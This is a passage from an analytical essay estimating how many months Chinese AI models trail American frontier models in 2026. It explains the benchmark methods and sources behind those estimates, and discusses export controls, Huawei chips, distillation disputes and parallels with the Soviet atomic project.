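R1 is harder to fit into this account because its lag of four months or less was at most about half of V3's. Amodei attributed the short lag to the newness of reasoning models. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, he wrote that the industry had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily build good ones. If he was right, R1 came so soon after o1 partly because OpenAI had only just started building reasoning models and had not had time to get far ahead. The same thing could happen whenever a new method appears, and a long lead in the old method would then give little protection. Amodei expected this crossover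 to end quickly, as companies put more computing power into reasoning models and those with the most chips pulled ahead again.

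## How far behind are Chinese AI models in late 2026?

The best Chinese AI models were probably four to seven months behind the best released American ones in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most estimates based on a broad set of tests fall in or near that range. In November, one report put the lag at up to nine months. Other published figures, such as a gap of 2.7 or 3 percent, are percentages of test scores and don't measure time, so they don't show that China has almost caught up.

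### The estimates

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. It also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This differs slightly from comparing Chinese models with American ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba sells access to some of its models without publishing their parameters.

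The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the American government. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, but did not give the lag in months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, with an American model six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

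The percentages come from Stanford University's annual AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the index's statement that the gap "has effectively closed", and The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. The table also includes a calculation for the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

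| Date | Source | Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek V3.1 and the best US model | 19 benchmarks | US model solves over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | Best Chinese and best US model | Users' votes | 2.7% |
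| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Combined score from five fields | about 8 months |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Combined score | about 6 months; 4 in cyber |
| By July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
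| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the best US models | LiveBench, a question-answering test | 3% |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Press reports and rankings | up to 9 months |

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI borrowed its method from exam design. Examiners use item response theory to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once, from a record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

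chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The formula is useful because of what it implies about odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI scales its scores so that every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 1,260, and DeepSeek's model scored 800:

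ratio of odds = 3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

In its July report, CAISI equates 400 points with a tenfold increase, which makes 200 points worth slightly more than a tripling and the ratio about 14. Using the lower figure, these are the chances the two models would have on three tasks of different difficulty:

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
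|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same 460-point difference corresponds to 48 percentage points on the hard task and only nine on the easy one. CAISI's results show a similar spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests. But on PortBench, where a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A journalist could truthfully report that DeepSeek was 3 percent or 44 percent below GPT-5.5, depending on the test.

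Using a single score assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds on every task, yet both models solved 96 percent of the problems in one of the mathematics contests. Neither 460 points nor a ratio of 12 measures the lag in time, so CAISI looked for the American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

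### What a gap of 3 percent means

Stanford's 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 percent. That puts the Chinese model at about 1,464. On a rating scale of this kind, the difference of 39 points converts directly into a forecast of the votes:

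chance that users prefer the stronger model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

At these ratings, users would choose Claude's answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage gap between the ratings is not meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4 percent, but users would choose Claude's answer just as often.

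The near-even vote makes Stanford's claim that the two countries' models "have traded the lead multiple times" plausible for ordinary conversation. But two models can both answer an ordinary question well while only one can finish a long software project. We also can't infer from a 56 percent preference how long China will take to match Opus 4.6.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 percent has a firmer basis, since a LiveBench score of zero means a model earned no points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Measured by lost points, DeepSeek's model did 14 percent worse, losing 18.9 to Anthropic's 16.6. Robert Lea's report for Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in scores had fallen from 15 percent earlier in the year to 9 percent in May and then to 3 percent. This is some evidence that Chinese models were catching up on LiveBench. However,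 scores on any test bunch together as models approach full marks, so the percentage gap can shrink even while the follower stays as many months behind. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

### How Epoch gets both eight points and four months

Epoch AI's two figures for open-weight models, eight ECI points and four months, seem to conflict. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of eight points takes almost seven months. Epoch also compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

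The figures can both be right because they measure different things. The gap in points compares the two sides' best models at the same moment, while the lag measures the time since the leader passed the follower's level. The gap converts neatly into a lag only if the leader improves at a steady pace, and it didn't. The best American score stayed at about 150 from August to mid-November 2025, then climbed quickly. From October 2025 to April 2026 it rose by 11.4 points, or about 21 a year. At that pace, eight points take about four and a half months. The remaining half-month could easily come from how Epoch matches and averages the scores.

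The next table applies both measures to Chinese models from 2026, using Epoch's scores. The lag starts at the release of the first American model with a higher score.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Points behind the best US model | First US model with a higher score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 7.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 12.5 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
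| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 10.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.9 |

The first two rows show that a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart and scored within two points of each other, but their lags differ by three and a half months. This is because GPT-5's score of 150 fell between theirs, and no American model did much better for three months after GPT-5 came out.

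GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, between those two Chinese releases. It raised the best American score by about three points, which widened the gap in points for every Chinese model. Kimi K2.6's lag was still five months, because that lag is counted from November, when Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level. A sudden advance by the leader therefore widens the gap in points immediately, but affects the lag in months only later, when the follower tries to reach the new level.

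Epoch's scores are also uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. If we hold the American scores fixed, the lag would be about seven months at the lower end of that range and less than three months at the upper end.

### The Chinese releases of summer 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company with close ties to Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also came closest to Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older, on AISI's 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. The lag was somewhat longer when AISI had models carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

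Kimi K3 caused much more alarm when Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released within the previous six weeks, in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40 percent less.

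A week later, the British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

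The testers also gave the models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The worst an attacker can do with such a weakness is run any code he likes. The best American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 on none. These were preliminary results from a few tests, but they are strong evidence that China had not erased the lead, at least in hacking.

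Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and did much more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models by a mixture of tests. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, that was seven points above GLM-5.2, level with Kimi K3, and three points below Claude Opus 5. Z.ai held back the model's parameters at first so that selected security firms could test its hacking skills.

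Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models in the meantime.

### Whose tests?

Chinese models consistently look closer to the frontier in their developers' own results than in outside tests. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's scores seem accurate, since CAISI repeated one of its tests and got the same result. The estimates differ because DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores.

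CAISI's set included held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep private. A model's training data may include the questions from a public test, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. Relative to American models, V4 Pro did worst on PortBench, on a set of hacking challenges, and on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of visual puzzles where it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both less than nine weeks old at the time. But it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the 60 percent CAISI had recorded for the older Opus 4.6.

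Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3 and reported that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or tool use, and none tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

American companies also select flattering tests, but Z.ai has an extra motive. It is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and, according to Interconnects, its share price responds directly to its position in rankings. Interconnects still thinks that GLM-5.3's published scores are real and that the model is probably good at fewer things than its American rivals.

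CAISI's motives are also open to question, though there is little sign that it exaggerated how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap where CAISI showed a widening one. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". But on Epoch's scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind and GLM-5.2 almost seven, both slightly more than CAISI estimated.

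A better criticism is that CAISI treated DeepSeek V4 Pro as the Chinese frontier. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but Epoch rates Kimi K2.6 slightly higher, so by Epoch's scores China's lag in late April was closer to five months than to eight. The shorter lag is not certain, because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

### Models that companies have not released

Lags counted from release dates understate the American lead, because American companies tend to wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing a model. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly to test it for safety. During those months the Chinese companies keep improving theirs. The correction is simple if both delays are known:

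lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February, six weeks earlier. If a Chinese company released a comparable model a week after finishing it, the true lag would be five weeks longer than the gap between the release dates. Adding those five weeks would raise CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 from six months to a little over seven. scaling01 likewise allows about a month for American safety testing.

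The lead hidden in unreleased models could sometimes be larger. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and argued that nobody would have talked of China catching up if the companies had released them. This is guesswork, and outsiders usually can't check it until months later. The correction for this hidden lead may shrink if Chinese companies start to delay their own releases, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's parameters.

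### Did the gap widen in the autumn?

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. In August the best Chinese model had trailed the leader by only three points.

Much of that change comes from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November. It added tests on which Chinese models do less well, including one of how often a model states falsehoods. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, and Moonshot is unlikely to have released a successor 13 points worse. The three-point gap in August and the 18-point gap in November are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

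The nine-month figure is also weaker than it sounds, because it is a projection rather than a measurement. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware starts from that estimate and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if new American restrictions slow Chinese companies down.

The best evidence that the gap has widened is a comparison that Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch AI. It put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Kimi K3 had lagged by four to five months in July. An increase of about two months is believable, since several American companies had released stronger models by then, but it is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Only weeks earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had reported the smallest gap on record.

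### When will a Chinese model match Claude Mythos Preview?

All the lags so far measure how long ago American models reached a Chinese model's current level. scaling01 also tried to forecast how long China would need to reach the best American level, which he calls the forward-looking gap. His target was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched only as part of a programme called Glasswing.

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Chinese models on difficult practical tasks. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57 percent at exploiting weaknesses in Chrome, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, and 80 percent on PortBench, compared with 42 percent for GLM-5.2. On a test of graduate-level science questions, their scores were only two points apart.

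Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at an ECI of about 161. He then extended the trends of Chinese models until they reached that level:

| Trend extended | Date of a Chinese equal | Months after Mythos Preview's launch | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models overall | 7 March 2027 | 11 | December 2026 to June 2027 |
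| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | October 2026 to April 2027 |

By this forecast, the lag at Mythos Preview's level will be about twice the four to five months that scaling01 found by looking back from Kimi K3. The dates for Moonshot and Z.ai are probably a little early, because he chose the Chinese companies that had been improving fastest. The ranges also don't include the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own score.

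Epoch's later scores leave Chinese companies with a slightly larger gap to close than scaling01 assumed. Epoch has raised Kimi K3's score from the preliminary 155.5 that he used to 157.3. But it has also raised the score for Fable 5, which he believes to be a smaller relative of Mythos Preview, from 160 to 162.5.

A Chinese model that matches American models on the index might still trail them in hacking, where Kimi K3 was well behind the best of them. In November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese releases were falling short in cybersecurity in particular, and it mentioned no Chinese equal to Mythos Preview. If no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview in hacking by 7 November, the lag had already reached seven months, or more than eight counted from the day Anthropic's staff could first use the model.

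## Do the same causes shorten both leads?

Some of the causes that ended the atomic monopoly early also shorten the American lead in AI. The Soviet Union and China both found substitutes for materials that the United States tried to deny them. Both also learned from American work and knew from American successes what was possible. The main difference is that the Soviet Union had a fixed goal, while Chinese AI companies are chasing rivals that keep improving, so they can copy a great deal and still stay months behind.

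### Uranium and chips

By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Since October 2022, the United States has tried something similar with the best AI chips by requiring licences to export them to China. It also restricts exports of the equipment for making them.

Washington has had to keep revising these rules. The 2022 version restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the result to China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced this test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide limits, the AI Diffusion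 Rule. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Nvidia calling them "unprecedented and misguided". That May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them.

The Soviets got round their uranium shortage by mining low-grade ore at home and taking more uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Chinese companies have done much the same, using weaker chips from Huawei and getting Nvidia's chips abroad. But advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium was. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it, whereas making advanced chips requires machines that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict.

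The Soviets needed a few hundred tons of uranium for their first bombs, and once they had it, a uranium shortage could no longer delay their first test. But a chip shortage can hold back a follower in AI indefinitely, because companies use more computing power for each new generation of models.

### Chips that never enter China

Until November 2026, American controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), this let Chinese companies use foreign data centres to rent chips they could not import. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

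Anyone who counted only the chips inside China would miss that quarter. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they estimated Soviet uranium from the deposits they knew about.

Some chips also reach Chinese companies illegally, though it is unclear how many. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies may not have broken the rules, because they could have rented the chips abroad.

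The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the data centre will not say enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. Suppliers also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

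The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. With 750 chips of the same speed, the main training would have taken about five months, so a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 on rented chips without crossing the threshold. But newer models are much larger. GLM-5.5, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) is developing, has about three trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3.

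In late November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were falling behind schedule. The story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but might now delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents its chips and prefers foreign suppliers, expected that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

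The new chip rule can't explain much of the delay so far. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese customers had until mid-February 2027, 90 days later, to obtain licences. One of the sources blamed GLM-5.5's missed date partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The chip rule will matter mainly from now on, and its effect will depend on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

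### Huawei's chips

In 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, summarising a Financial Times report, says Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, which is less demanding.

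DeepSeek is now trying again to move to Huawei's Ascend chips, which also means rewriting software it built for Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware compares the coming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| Measure | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second when running a model | 2 quadrillion | 50 quadrillion | 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
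| Speed of access to memory | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s | about 5 times |
| Speed of connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | 1.3 times |

If both companies counted calculations in the same 4-bit format, as the first row assumes, Huawei would need 25 of its chips to do as much arithmetic as one of Nvidia's. The real disadvantage varies with the task, because a chip's speed often depends on how fast its memory supplies data, and Nvidia's memory is only about five times as fast.

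Soviet miners also had to make up for poor ore by digging more of it, and Stalin could use prisoners for the work. China can't solve its chip problem with labour alone, because it needs the restricted machines to make more chips and more electricity to run those chips.

### Do the controls widen the gap?

American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of the people best placed to judge think this advantage is decisive. TheWhiteBox, a newsletter, quotes Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, saying in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. The head of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Anthropic argues, in a paper with two scenarios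 for 2028, that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by then, though the company would benefit from weaker competitors.

The opposing case is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese companies had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier. Days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argues that Moonshot built its own training software because it was short of chips. Moonshot claims that a new training method lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as it otherwise would from 40 trillion.

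Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team had made up for much of the shortage. But he added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, so K3 does not show what they could do without Nvidia. K3 also fell short of the best American models, so SemiAnalysis had not been wrong about the frontier. Moonshot also publishes its methods, and American companies can use them on many more chips.

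The controls also push China to develop its own chips, but China has other reasons to do so. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that when Nvidia offered the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American rules, Beijing warned companies against buying it. China would therefore probably keep trying to replace Nvidia even if Washington relaxed its rules.

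The two arguments mostly concern different periods. The controls probably widen the gap over the next year or two, because a Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips has no good substitute. Over a longer period, Huawei may catch up, and the controls will have given it more customers.

### Distillation and espionage

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies' terms of service forbid rivals from distilling their models, and the companies object when rivals do it.

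OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

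By September the numbers were much larger. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with daily averages added because the periods differ:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
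| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts come from the accuser and outsiders can't check them, but the American government has supported the charge. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

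Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. Its business chief, Huang Zhenxin, credits changes to the model's architecture and training, according to World Journal's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". American companies have also distilled one another's models. Elon Musk has said that his company used OpenAI's models to help develop Grok.

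Soviet spies copied secret American government documents. A company that distils Claude uses a product that Anthropic sells to the public, even if the company lies about its identity. A leader that sells access to its best model will therefore always let rivals learn something from it, whereas the Soviets learned nothing about how to build a bomb from the American stockpile. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not released to the general public.

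### How much does distillation add?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has given one of the few estimates measured in months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the Chinese lag at three to six months and reports his view that it could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation shortens the lag by nearly three to six months.

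Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. Spying therefore shortened that lead by a fifth to a third, while Khan's estimate implies that distillation shortens the AI lead by almost half. Both figures are expert judgments rather than measurements, so the comparison is rough.

A small model can learn a lot from a large one's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters on the written reasoning of commercial American models. On simple math word problems, its score rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3 percent. On a harder set of problems, training on the reasoning raised the score only to between 12 and 16 percent, compared with 11 percent from the final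 answers. Results from a model this small don't show how much distillation helps a company already close to the frontier.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that distillation is decisive. In February 2026 he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, though he thought this was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. His main reason for doubt is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the follower still needs chips. Similarly, stolen designs were of little use to the Soviets until they had a reactor to make plutonium.

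Lambert wrote this, and dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, before Anthropic reported more than ten times as many. By July, DeepSeek was collecting several times 150,000 exchanges in a day. But in August he said again that distillation was not the major factor.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian summary of TechCrunch reporting, quotes the researcher Braden Hancock replying that K3 came out only two weeks after Fable's public release, too little time to collect the data and train a model. His argument rules out Fable as the main source, but not older versions of Claude. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a study in which K3's reasoning closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6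 Sol on some questions. The researchers said the resemblance could not prove that Moonshot had distilled those models.

Better evidence may come in 2027. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and Reuters' sources say such measures have already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. If Khan is right, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably. But Washington tightened the chip rules at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

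### People, papers and purchases

Chinese companies also learn from American ones in undisputed ways. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the main AI conference, and one of Moonshot's founders studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. A Manhattan Project scientist could not have openly taken what he knew to Moscow. The Soviets relied instead on spies, the published Smyth Report, and German specialists who had worked on a much less successful project.

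American suppliers help too. In August Interconnects reported that American data companies were selling training material to Chinese AI companies, probably including many of the same reinforcement-learning tasks that American developers use. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that part of the Chinese lag is the time until an American customer's exclusive rights expire and a Chinese company can buy the same data. If so, that part of the lag does not reflect a difference in skill.

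Knowledge also travels from China to the United States. The Soviet Union published nothing about its bomb that the Americans could use, but Chinese companies regularly explain how they trained their models. This makes open publication less of a threat to the American lead than espionage was, because the United States learns from it too.

### State priority, and knowing that it works

Stalin put the bomb ahead of almost everything else in the Soviet economy. China's government supports AI but has not taken over the work in that way. DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, and Z.ai raises money on the stock market.

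State involvement has not always helped DeepSeek. Officials wanted it to use Huawei's chips, and the failed attempt delayed its next model. But The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, some of which show the government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. If Beijing gave frontier models the priority that Stalin gave the bomb, today's lag would be a poor guide to how quickly China could catch up. Groves made a similar mistake when he judged the Soviet economy by how it worked in normal times.

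The two cases are most alike in what the follower learned from seeing the leader succeed. Hiroshima showed Stalin that a bomb would work, and ChatGPT seems to have shown something similar to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that Liang's company had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022.

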